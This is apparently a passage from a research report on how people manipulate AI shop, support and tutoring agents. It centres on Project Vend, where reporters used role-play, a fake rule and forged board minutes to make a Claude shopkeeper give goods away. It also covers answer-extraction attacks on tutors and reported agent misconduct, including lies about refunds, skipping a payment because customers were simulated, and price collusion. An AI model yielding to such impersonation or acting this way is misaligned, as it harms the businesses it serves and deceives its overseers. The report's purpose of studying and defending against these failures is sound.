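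The clearest example with a named product is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Fast Company reports that people got past its shopping instructions between late 2025 and early 2026. Reddit users traded observations about the simple filter meant to keep it on topic, and security researchers separately got it to answer questions on almost any subject. Sharing discoveries is an essential part of how people adapt to an agent, but it is unknown how many people used this one. Amazon may also have changed Rufus during this period.

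Some of the most popular stories have weaker support. In spring 2026, posts that all used the same image as proof claimed that McDonald's support bot would debug programs for free. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that McDonald's believed the screenshots were fraudulent. The claim is probably false, but the rebuttal relies on an anonymous account of the company's own investigation.

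A similar claim about Pepper, the bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, is harder to dismiss. A Chipotle spokesperson told CIO that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. In June, *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reported that developers had connected Pepper to a coding program and published the result, and that Chipotle had then changed its product to stop them. The two accounts conflict unless Chipotle changed the bot in between. Wright interviewed one of the developers and gives details that a faked screenshot would not explain, but his account of what the bot could do seems to come mainly from the developers. The original image may still have been fake.

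The developer told Wright that the project began as a joke and had appealed to programmers tired of paying for AI tools. He invited others to do the same with the bots of several large retailers. Lawyers Wright consulted thought that using a free public bot for unrelated tasks was unlikely to be a computer crime. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Another thought that publicly inviting others to copy the method was legally riskier than using the bot.

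Viral posts are a bad way to count how many people game support bots, because fakes inflate the count and people who find a profitable exploit have good reason to keep quiet. Some sell the access they gain. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes resellers, mostly in China, who offer cheap access to language models by pooling free trials, unprotected support bots and sometimes stolen credit cards. Their customers benefit from a bot's weakness without talking to the bot or knowing which company pays.

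None of these reports includes a company's own figure for how often customers try to game its support bot. The closest figure is in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft* (Roberts, 2026), where Collison estimates that token thieves make up one in six new customers signing up with AI firms. Stripe processes payments for many companies, so Collison is well placed to know, but opening accounts to steal tokens is a different kind of abuse that takes more planning than asking a shop's bot for help with homework. The share among support customers could be far lower.

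### Ordering at a drive-through

Drive-through restaurants look like a good place to study adaptation, since the same drivers may come back every week and the restaurant records every order. But the published problems there are about mistakes. *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that McDonald's is testing an ordering assistant called Archy, after ending an earlier partnership with IBM because of accuracy problems. Mishearing orders is a mismatch problem, which can occur even if every driver is honest.

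Drivers also have less to gain than online shoppers. Menu prices are normally fixed, and staff see an order before they hand over the food, so they have a chance to stop an absurd one. If a shop lets its chatbot take orders, there may be nobody to check them until someone packs the goods.

### Limits the bot can't argue away

τ-bench contains a simple illustration of the difference between a rule that the agent follows and a rule that the software enforces. If the agent tries to charge a payment card that isn't on the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The airline's baggage allowance, by contrast, appears only in the policy document, and the agent itself fills in how many bags the customer must pay for. A persuasive customer might therefore win free bags, but no argument will get an unlisted card past the tool.

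A company can use the same design for discounts. If the bot can apply only existing codes, and none of them takes off more than 10%, even a customer who knows everything about the bot will pay at least 90% of the price. Training an opponent against an agent, as Timbers and colleagues did, gives a lower bound on what a person could win. The most generous action the tools would carry out gives an upper bound, which the company can work out before release without simulated customers. Limiting the number of requests per order would also hinder people who start new conversations until one goes their way.

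The case for outside limits is strongest where a bot's powers are dangerous. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier reports that attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Instagram's spokesperson said the company had fixed the problem, so this case is better confirmed than the discount and coding stories, though the number of accounts affected is unclear. He argues that companies can block particular tactics but not the whole class of them, and that chatbots built on language models aren't trustworthy enough for this kind of job.

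Limits also have drawbacks. A bot that can't offer an unhappy customer anything has to pass the complaint to an employee, whose time it was supposed to save. CIO says something similar about free use, that the available ways of locking a bot down can undermine the reason for having one. Customers can also still learn to complain to get whatever the limit allows. If the bot may give 10% to people who seem upset, anyone who hears about it can act upset.

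Limits on tools also don't control what a bot promises. It may tell a customer they will get 80% off when no such code exists, leaving the company with a dispute like the one the British owner described. Training against τ-bench's pass-or-fail score wouldn't discourage the promise, because the database would still be correct. A company would need a separate check on messages that mention prices or refunds, or a clear statement that only discounts shown at checkout count.

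### If most customers never try

*This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion article about the free use of support bots, suggests that companies may do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers well. Most people with a late parcel just want it delivered, and obstacles meant for the few who cheat also slow down everyone else.

Whether this is right depends on what a successful attempt costs. If a share $g$ of customers try to game the bot, a share $s$ of those succeed, and each success costs $L$, the average cost per customer is $g \times s \times L$. The table uses invented figures, with $s$ set to one half.

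| What the customer gets | Cost of each success | Average cost if 1 in 200 try | Average cost if 1 in 10 try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers on other subjects | £0.10 | 0.025p | 0.5p |
| 80% off a £100 order | £80 | 20p | £4 |
| 10% off a £100 order, the most the tools allow | £10 | 2.5p | 50p |

Ignoring free answers is reasonable in both columns, so long as each person asks for only a few. It stops being reasonable when a reseller sends thousands of requests a day through one bot, but a cap on use per visitor or on answer length would deal with this with little effect on ordinary customers. Ignoring large discounts may look affordable while one customer in 200 tries to get one, but that share could grow quickly once somebody posts a method that works.

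Customers of the shop run by the AI model Claude, described in the next section, did talk the agent into giveaways. For ordinary support bots, figures for $g$ and its growth are missing. Companies could estimate both from their own records by counting requests that the policy forbids, separately for new and returning customers.

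## Project Vend: a shop run by Claude and the customers who talked it into giveaways

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees soon talked it into bad deals. Anthropic later lent the shopkeeper to The Wall Street Journal, and within three weeks reporters there had twice gotten it to make everything free. The shop's customers shared a chat channel, so they could see which tricks worked for others, while people in the negotiation contests couldn't see each other's games.

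### The shop and its instructions

The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was called Claudius. It chose what to stock, set the prices on the iPad and ordered goods by email. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, refilled the fridge and also played the wholesalers without telling the agent. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was longer than the model could read at once. Its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, wrote to it on Slack.

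Anthropic instructed Claudius to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. But the model wasn't trained on the profits it made, so a sale at a loss didn't change it. Its only record of the mistake was in its notes and recent messages.

### Customers made from a formula

Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, had language models run a vending machine with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. An agent's score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, and the one person who tried the task scored $844. Every model had runs that failed, usually because the agent tried to restock before a delivery had arrived and drew the wrong conclusion. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed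 and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

The simulated customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a usual price $p_{\text{ref}}$, a normal number of daily sales and an elasticity $e$, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of goods on offer. Without those adjustments, the calculation amounts to roughly this:

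$$\text{sales} = \text{normal sales} \times \left(1 + e\,\frac{p - p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Suppose a can costs the agent $1, its usual price is $2, normal sales are 10 a day and the price elasticity is −2. At $2 the agent sells 10 cans and makes a profit of $10 a day. At $1.50 it sells 15 cans and at $2.50 it sells 5. Its profit is $7.50 in both cases. An agent that has found the $2 price can keep it.

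The simulated customers in Vending-Bench can't ask for a discount, so an agent that would grant every request loses nothing by it. They also don't remember past prices or tell friends about them, so a giveaway on Monday has no effect on what they will pay on Tuesday. The wholesalers are more responsive because GPT-4o writes their emails, but the agent is buying from them.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic trained Claude on Vending-Bench or any similar simulator. In *Project Vend* (2025), its account of the second phase, Anthropic writes that it did not specifically train a model to be a shopkeeper. In its earlier report, it mentions rewarding sound business decisions through reinforcement learning only as something to try in the longer term. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was generous because of Claude's general training as a helpful assistant. Project Vend is therefore weak evidence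 about what an agent learns from a fixed simulator, but good evidence of what people do once they notice that an agent tends to agree to requests.

### The first month

Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in on prices. Employees got discount codes by asking, and many others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

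The cubes began as one employee's joke. Others copied the request, and Claudius started quoting prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also passed up a profitable sale. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

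Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, the shop loses money on any item that costs it more than 75% of the list price. A snack bought for $2.40 and listed at $3.00 would lose 15 cents instead of earning 60. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, so customers who had missed a discount could wait for the next one.

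Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value over the month, which shows that the business lost money. It did not publish how many people asked for discounts, or how often they succeeded, in the first week and in the last. Without those counts, nobody can say how much of the loss came from customers learning to exploit Claude and how much came from Claude being easy to persuade from the start.

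### One customer's question, another's $50,000

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes in more detail how customers build on each other. By then the company had seven machines in the offices of AI firms and related companies, with more than 500 users, and it usually saw several attempts to fool the agents at each site every day. The machines had taken in over $14,000 in sales, but no agent had made a meaningful profit.

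At one site, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was holding a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of these $50 credits. The agent offered him $1,000 of credit for his $1,000. Ben asked it to recalculate, and it agreed to $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just received.

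Mark found the weakness apparently without looking for it, and Ben could exploit it just by reading the agent's reply and multiplying. Another customer had earlier got the agent to begin its messages with scores for trust and business. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more focused on raising those scores than on profit, so the customer had in effect given it a new goal. Most of the potential losses never happened. After someone asked whether the happy hour was affordable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

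### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company looked for people who would. Journalist Joanna Stern describes what followed in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

The trial began in mid-November with a balance of $1,000 and the older set-up, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Only a handful of journalists were in the Slack channel, and Claudius was strict with them. It wrote that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions", refused to stock cigarettes and objected to selling underwear.

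Then the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 people. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually announced a two-hour event when everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, got the free prices to last. He told Claudius that it was breaking a nonexistent company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero.

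Around the same time, Claudius ordered a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. It was by then more than $1,000 in the red. (The headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.)

After a week, Anthropic switched to a newer set-up in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported to a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special orders.

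Long returned and posted a document purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated. Cash replied that Long had to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that otherwise Claudius should publicly call it a fake. But after more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

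### Who learned from whom

Long's two attempts are the clearest sign of a person learning. She needed 140 messages of role-play to win two free hours, while Barry used a false rule to get free prices with no end date, apparently with much less effort. When Long returned, she also relied on false authority, using it against the supervisor blocking her. Stern does not say whether Long took the idea from Barry, but he had used it in the same newsroom, and Stern describes colleagues who "collectively tried to outsmart" the agent.

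Claudius also set one price for everybody, so when one reporter talked it into making snacks free, they were free even for colleagues who had never written to the agent. In the invented market with the falling price, by contrast, each buyer has to learn the schedule to benefit from it.

Anthropic changed the agent between Long's two attempts, so her progress is not adaptation in the strict sense. Her second success shows she could find a weakness in the repaired version, much as expert players have done with repaired game programs. The week with the older set-up comes closer to adaptation, since Claudius went from refusing nearly everything to charging nothing, but two other things also changed during that week.

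The number of people grew from a handful to nearly 70. Suppose each person has a 3% chance of finding a tactic that works, and nobody learns from anyone else. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 14% with five people ($1 - 0.97^5$) and 88% with 70. Opening the channel to more people could therefore have been enough to produce a success.

The agent's history also grew longer. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have broken down because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up. A full window makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals. If that happened, Claudius could have become easier to exploit even if the journalists had learned nothing. To separate the explanations, Anthropic would have had to compare experienced reporters with newcomers, both on a fresh copy of Claudius and on one that carried a week of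 messages, but it did not.

### Disaster or road map

Stern thought the trial was a complete disaster. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran it, disagreed. He praised the journalists as red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, and treated each failure as something to fix. He also pointed out that this version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic gives its customers.

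Wilkins wrote in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the disaster forced the team to end the trial after three weeks, but Stern reports only that Andon Labs ended it. The title's "advanced new AI" is also only partly accurate, because prices first fell to zero with the older model. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) was sceptical too, assuming that Anthropic had known how the trial would end. Anthropic openly wanted attackers. It also had reason to welcome the publicity, as the newspaper had reason to want a good story.

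How far the result applies to ordinary shops depends on what the reporters stood to gain. The fridge had no lock or sensors, only an honour system and a camera that Stern had bolted on, so anyone who just wanted a free snack could have taken one. Someone who spends hours of paid time trying to get a free bag of crisps is playing a game or working on an article, and most customers would give up long before the 140th message.

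Even when the stakes are too small for most people to bother manipulating an agent, a few may still try. If the agent controls a shop's prices, one person like Long can be enough to persuade it to make the stock free, and that person could be a reseller who plans to take it all. The trial shows that a group of about 70 motivated people included someone who could do this within days, but it doesn't show how common such people are among a supermarket's customers.

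### Supervisors, procedures and human approval

Meanwhile, Anthropic had made the shop in its own offices more successful. Over the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then to 4.5. It gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links so that people paid before Claudius ordered for them. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

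Anthropic gives figures only for the supervisor agent. After Seymour Cash arrived, the shop's concessions to customers changed as follows.

| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Cut in half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The figures count discounts and refunds, not the dollars they cost, so the large fall in discounts doesn't necessarily mean the shop gave away less money. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $6, which cost it $160. If it then gave 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes, it would lose $200. Anthropic concluded that the business may have begun to make money in spite of its chief executive.

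Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it refused only about one in nine. Refusals at that rate can't explain an 80% fall in discounts, unless Cash refused discount requests far more often than others. Most of the fall must have come from Claudius offering fewer discounts, perhaps because of clearer instructions or a better model, or from customers asking for fewer.

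A second agent helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a forged letter fools each of two independent checkers one time in ten, it fools both one time in a hundred. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots, so it was not an independent checker. In the newsroom, it also worked from what Claudius passed on. Both agents at first doubted Long's minutes but eventually accepted them.

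Anthropic counts procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic gives no figure for this change alone, and its profit chart covers months when the model, tools, instructions and number of machines all changed.

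The customers changed as well. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which helped, but adds that many had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. An engineer nearly got both agents to agree to a contract on the January price of onions, but a colleague told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Counting discounts alone would have missed these tricks. Reporters then broke the newer set-up within two weeks, which suggests that some of the improvement in the office came from customers losing interest.

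Human approval worked better in some cases. People at one of Andon Labs' sites copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to make the final purchase. Approval protects a shop only if the approver cares about the shop's money, though. At the newspaper, Stern herself had to approve purchases in the first week, and the PlayStation arrived anyway.

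Several of the worst failures happened because Claudius had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give it orders. At Anthropic, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion in a contest to name the chief executive. Claudius then announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the chief executive. The copied Slack profile, Barry's invented rule and Long's minutes exploited the same weakness. Better instructions may make an agent more suspicious of such claims. A firmer remedy is for the software to hold the list of people who can change prices, as τ-bench's tools do with payment cards.

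### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

Forged paperwork was less successful the following year. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff, that one editor had Claude write. Vendo was less good at ordinary purchasing. Given dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

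This is encouraging, but the test was short and the journalists mostly tried to get forbidden goods, which Claudius had also been good at refusing in 2025. People buying supplies for a conference also have little reason to haggle. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Six months in would be around the time the Journal's reporters were getting free snacks. Petersson may well be right about ordinary trade, but he sells this technology and the article includes no financial accounts.

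Andon Labs has also opened shops to the public. In San Francisco, it gave Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, $100,000 and a corporate credit card to set up a shop called Andon Market. Customers call Luna from an iPad in the shop to complete a purchase, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), so in principle they could bargain over every sale. The founders told Business Insider, which SFist cites, that they didn't expect to make money. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first weeks enthusiastically.

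By September, Andon Market was losing money fast, and a visitor from the local news site SFGate found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, and the shop also has two employees to pay. These expenses are enough to explain the losses without any haggling. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The founders say they want to find out what such agents can't yet do. Both explanations can be true, but a shop with few customers will teach them little about how customers learn to exploit an agent.

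In simulation, by contrast, agents run vending businesses very well. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In another version, several agents compete, each with its own machine. In the latest contest reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The competing models emailed each other about prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The 2025 simulation largely lacked this kind of strategic behavior from suppliers and rivals.

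Newer models may also treat simulated customers differently from real ones. Slides from a 2026 Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026) show Claude Fable 5 citing the fact that its customers were simulated as a reason to skip a payment. The slides also list lies about refunds among the behaviour Andon Labs saw in simulation. In Anthropic's office, older Claude models made the opposite mistake and gave customers too much. If an agent is tougher on customers it believes are simulated, a high score in simulation could come partly from behaviour it would not show in a real shop. Developers would then have no warning of how easily real people might talk it into a discount.

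## Tutoring software and students who extract answers

A student who gets a tutoring program to hand over an answer mostly loses out personally, since the exercise was meant to teach them how to find it, whereas a customer who talks a shop's agent into a discount takes money from the shop. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report of this student behavior to 1973, when Tait, Hartley and Anderson described it in students learning from a computer by teletype. The term "gaming the system" came three decades later, when Baker held a contest to replace "sleazing", a word coined by a high-school student.

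### Hints that end in the answer

Much of the research concerns Cognitive Tutors, programs that take students through mathematics problems one step at a time. In 2004, about 5% of American middle and high schools used them for algebra or geometry. Designers wrote the hints and the rules for giving them, so the tutors were not trained on simulated students.

The program checks each step as soon as the student enters it, and a student who is stuck can press a button for hints. Suppose the step is to choose the highest number on a graph's axis. The first hint might be that the axis has to fit all the data, and the second that the largest value is 47. The last hint would be to enter 50.

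This design allows two shortcuts. A student can press the button until the answer appears, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepts one. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, guessing in order takes 5.5 tries on average, or a few seconds of typing. Both shortcuts are much easier to discover than the rules of the rock-paper-scissors bots because they work the same way on every step.

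Aleven and Koedinger found in 2000 that misuse of help was linked to how much students learned. They also found that students often made the opposite mistake and did not ask for a hint after several errors. Making hints harder to get may therefore discourage students who already ask too rarely.

### Watching students in class

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues measured how common these shortcuts were. They defined gaming the system as getting correct answers and advancing through the curriculum by exploiting patterns in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. They distinguished this from cheating, which breaks a system's rules.

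The study followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 through a two-lesson unit on scatterplots, with a test before and after. Observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time in a preset order, using peripheral vision so that the student wouldn't notice. They recorded gaming when they saw several rapid, systematic wrong answers or help requests in that time.

Gaming made up 3% of the 563 observations, and the observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once. The 24% is probably too low, because they watched each student only about eight times. Someone who gamed 10% of the time would have had a 43% chance of never being seen doing it ($0.9^8$). *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game at least some of the time across the systems researchers had studied.

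Students who gamed the software more tended to score lower on the final test. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the final score's correlation with the first test (0.32) or with general achievement (0.36), and it was still −0.34 after the researchers adjusted for both. Chatting about other things had a weaker correlation with the final score (−0.19), which was not statistically significant.

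Students who gamed a lot also knew less to begin with, so Baker and colleagues compared them with others who had started equally low.

| Group | Students | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen gaming more than 10% of the time | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similarly low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Everyone never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap between 44% and 68% is large, but with only eight students in the first group it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Gaming also may not have caused the lower scores. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game because they care more about finishing than learning, or because they give up on the steps they find hardest. The researchers doubt boredom explains it, since the heavy gamers were off task in other ways about as often as everybody else.

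The same students used the same tutor throughout, but two lessons are too short to show whether gaming grows as students get to know a program. Researchers later trained software on examples to detect gaming from a tutor's logs. A school could use it to follow each student for a year without an observer.

Baker also gives a reason to distrust laboratory evidence on this subject. A colleague told him that when students started gaming in her lab, she told them to stop and they did. In classrooms, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

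### Delays, penalties and better manners

Earlier tutoring software gave the answer on demand, and designers introduced staged hints partly because students overused that feature. Once students learned to click through the stages, some designers removed the final hint and others made students wait before each new one. In 2004, Baker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet conclusively shown what these changes achieved.

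A wait slows clicking, but a student can spend it talking to a neighbour instead of reading the hint. Removing the final hint leaves some students stuck. If asking for hints is penalised, a student who fears losing marks may guess instead, and on a multiple-choice question guessing can be quicker than reading.

Some tutoring programs advance students only after they show a skill by getting steps right on the first try. This should keep students from advancing by guessing, since a first guess is usually wrong. But the program eventually runs out of problems and repeats old ones. Teachers also reported moving slow students on to the next lesson so that they wouldn't fall too far behind. A patient student could therefore finish without learning much.

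Discouraging help requests can reduce them. Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, tested a tutor that offered help unasked and dissuaded students from requesting more unless they really needed it. Dissuaded students asked much less often. Among students with low initial scores, the dissuaded ones gained slightly more, though the difference was borderline significant. Students who asked for less help scored higher on the final test, but this would happen even if help were harmless, because stronger students need less of it. The paper also discusses a new type of help abuse, so the change did not end misuse.

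Another approach is to teach students to use hints well. Education Week (2011) reported on two trials of a tutor that prompted students to work more reflectively. Students using the ordinary program clicked straight through to the answer in 70% of their help requests in the first trial and 60% in the second, compared with 48% and 45% for those using the new version. These percentages are far higher than the 3% from the classroom study because they count only help requests, whereas the classroom observers counted everything a student did.

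Baker and colleagues predicted that students would find new ways to game each redesigned tutor. They warned that a general fix would affect every student, though only a minority misuse the program, and that reducing gaming might not improve learning if gaming is only a symptom of how a student approaches the work. They preferred a tutor that detects gaming as it happens and responds only to the student doing it. They also suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use for grading, but conceded that a student might score well on it just by appearing to try.

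### Tutors built on language models

Students can ask a language model for the answer in any words and argue if it refuses, instead of clicking through a fixed sequence of hints. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 for maths practice. The students often asked it for the answer, and when they later worked without it, they did worse than classmates who had never had it.

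Developers therefore instruct tutors to guide students without giving the solution. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, April 2026) tested how well such instructions hold. (This is not the Zhao who trained the customer service agent at Meituan.) The researchers gave each tutor 240 school maths problems along with the correct answers. The instructions forbade the tutor to reveal an answer and warned that the student would beg, mislead and pretend to be stuck. A program searched each message for the answer, and another language model then judged whether the message gave it away. This judge agreed well with two human readers, though on only 30 examples for each side of the conversation.

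No real students took part. All the simulated students were meant to be after the answer, but the researchers built them in several ways:

- The simplest sent ready-made messages, which either the researchers or a language model had written in advance.
- A plain simulated student was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions to extract the answer and a few examples of how to do it.
- Two improved versions either planned each message first or had a second agent remove the answer from the student's own messages.
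- The trained attacker was the same small model after further training on invented conversations, covering 1,000 other problems, in which a student keeps pressing a tutor for the answer.

The attacks included blunt demands, emotional pressure, flattery, deliberate mistakes that invite a correction, and false claims that revealing the answer would help the student learn. Among the ready-made messages, the false claims worked best, getting the answer in 74% of conversations on average across six tutors. Emotional pressure worked worst, at 47%. Blunt demands got the answer from the two most resistant tutors in only 6% and 11% of conversations, so a developer who tested only blunt demands would have thought both tutors were safe.

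### What the defences achieved

The researchers tried two defences. In one, the tutor writes out its reasoning about how to guide the student, then replies. In the other, a second agent checks each reply for the answer, and a third rewrites any reply that contains it. The table shows how often the tutor revealed the answer on the maths problems. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The researchers did not test the defences on TutorRL-7B, or the plain student on the largest model.

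| Tutor's model | Plain student: student gives the answer | Plain student: tutor gives it | Trained attacker: tutor gives it | Trained attacker, tutor reasons first | Trained attacker, replies checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 14% | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| TutorRL-7B | 66% | 17% | 83% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 10% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 4% | 70% | 3% | 4% |
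| Qwen2.5-72B | – | – | 80% | 8% | 8% |

In other subjects, the trained attacker got the answer from a basic tutor running on Qwen2.5-7B in 88% of conversations, the highest rate in the study. The rate was the same on multiple-choice questions (in philosophy, law, economics and health) and on programming tasks. Having the tutor reason first cut it to 10% on multiple choice and 41% on programming. Checking replies cut it only to 61% on multiple choice.

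Programming tutors often gave away the solution under little pressure. The tutor would start with guidance, move on to fragments of code, and finally join them into a complete working program. Even the plain student got the full solution 76% of the time. Each fragment may have been a reasonable hint, much as each stage of a Cognitive Tutor's help is reasonable until the last one.

OpenAI's GPT-5, the only commercial model tested, gave the trained attacker the answer in about 5% of maths conversations. Newer models may do better, so the rates for small open models are a poor guide to the strongest commercial tutors. GPT-5 also once told the student that the answer was between 9 and 11. The researchers did not count this as a leak, but a student whose homework program checks answers immediately would need at most three guesses.

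Zhao and colleagues measured the leak rate but not the quality of the hints, so a tutor that replied "keep trying" to everything would have had a perfect score. A developer also can't limit a tutor the way a shop can limit a bot's discounts, because withholding the answer key from a language model does little if the model can solve the problem itself.

### Simulated students who do the homework

The plain simulated students were supposed to extract the answer from the tutor, but in 61% to 75% of maths conversations with the three ordinary tutors they followed the hints, worked out the solution and gave it themselves. This happened more on easy problems than on hard ones (78% against 47% with the smallest tutor), which suggests that they were often solving the problems. The paper's formal description also puts the correct solution in the student's instructions, which would have made it easier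 to give the answer. Like the simulated customers who wrote politely and volunteered every detail, these students were more cooperative than the people they stood in for.

Each conversation ended as soon as either side gave the answer, which makes a weak tutor look strong because its resistance goes untested once the student solves the problem. TutorRL-7B leaked the answer in 17% of its conversations with the plain student, but the student solved the problem first in 66%. The tutor leaked the answer in half of the remaining 34%.

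TutorRL-7B is the closest case here to an agent trained against a fixed simulator. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated students, to help without giving answers away. Against the trained attacker, it leaked answers about as often as Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built from (83% and 82%), but its leaks came about two turns later on average. The training may have improved its teaching in other ways.

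A tutor trained on cooperative students learns little about resisting attempts to extract answers, because it rarely leaks answers to cooperative students. Suppose a developer trained the Qwen2.5-32B tutor against the plain student, with a penalty for leaking, by comparing eight attempts at each problem, as in the Meituan agent's training. The tutor leaks 4% of the time, so if the attempts are independent, 72% of the groups of eight would contain no leaks ($0.96^8$). In those groups the penalty would be the same for every attempt, so the tutor would learn nothing from it. Against the trained attacker, the tutor leaks 70% of the time, and about 94% of groups would contain both attempts that leak and attempts that don't.

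A developer might also reward the tutor whenever the student reaches the right answer. If the simulated student can already do school maths, this reward would mostly measure the student's ability, and a tutor that contributed nothing would still get it often. The student had already been instructed to be difficult, so better wording alone may not fix this. A later section discusses training against simulated users who have learned to be difficult.

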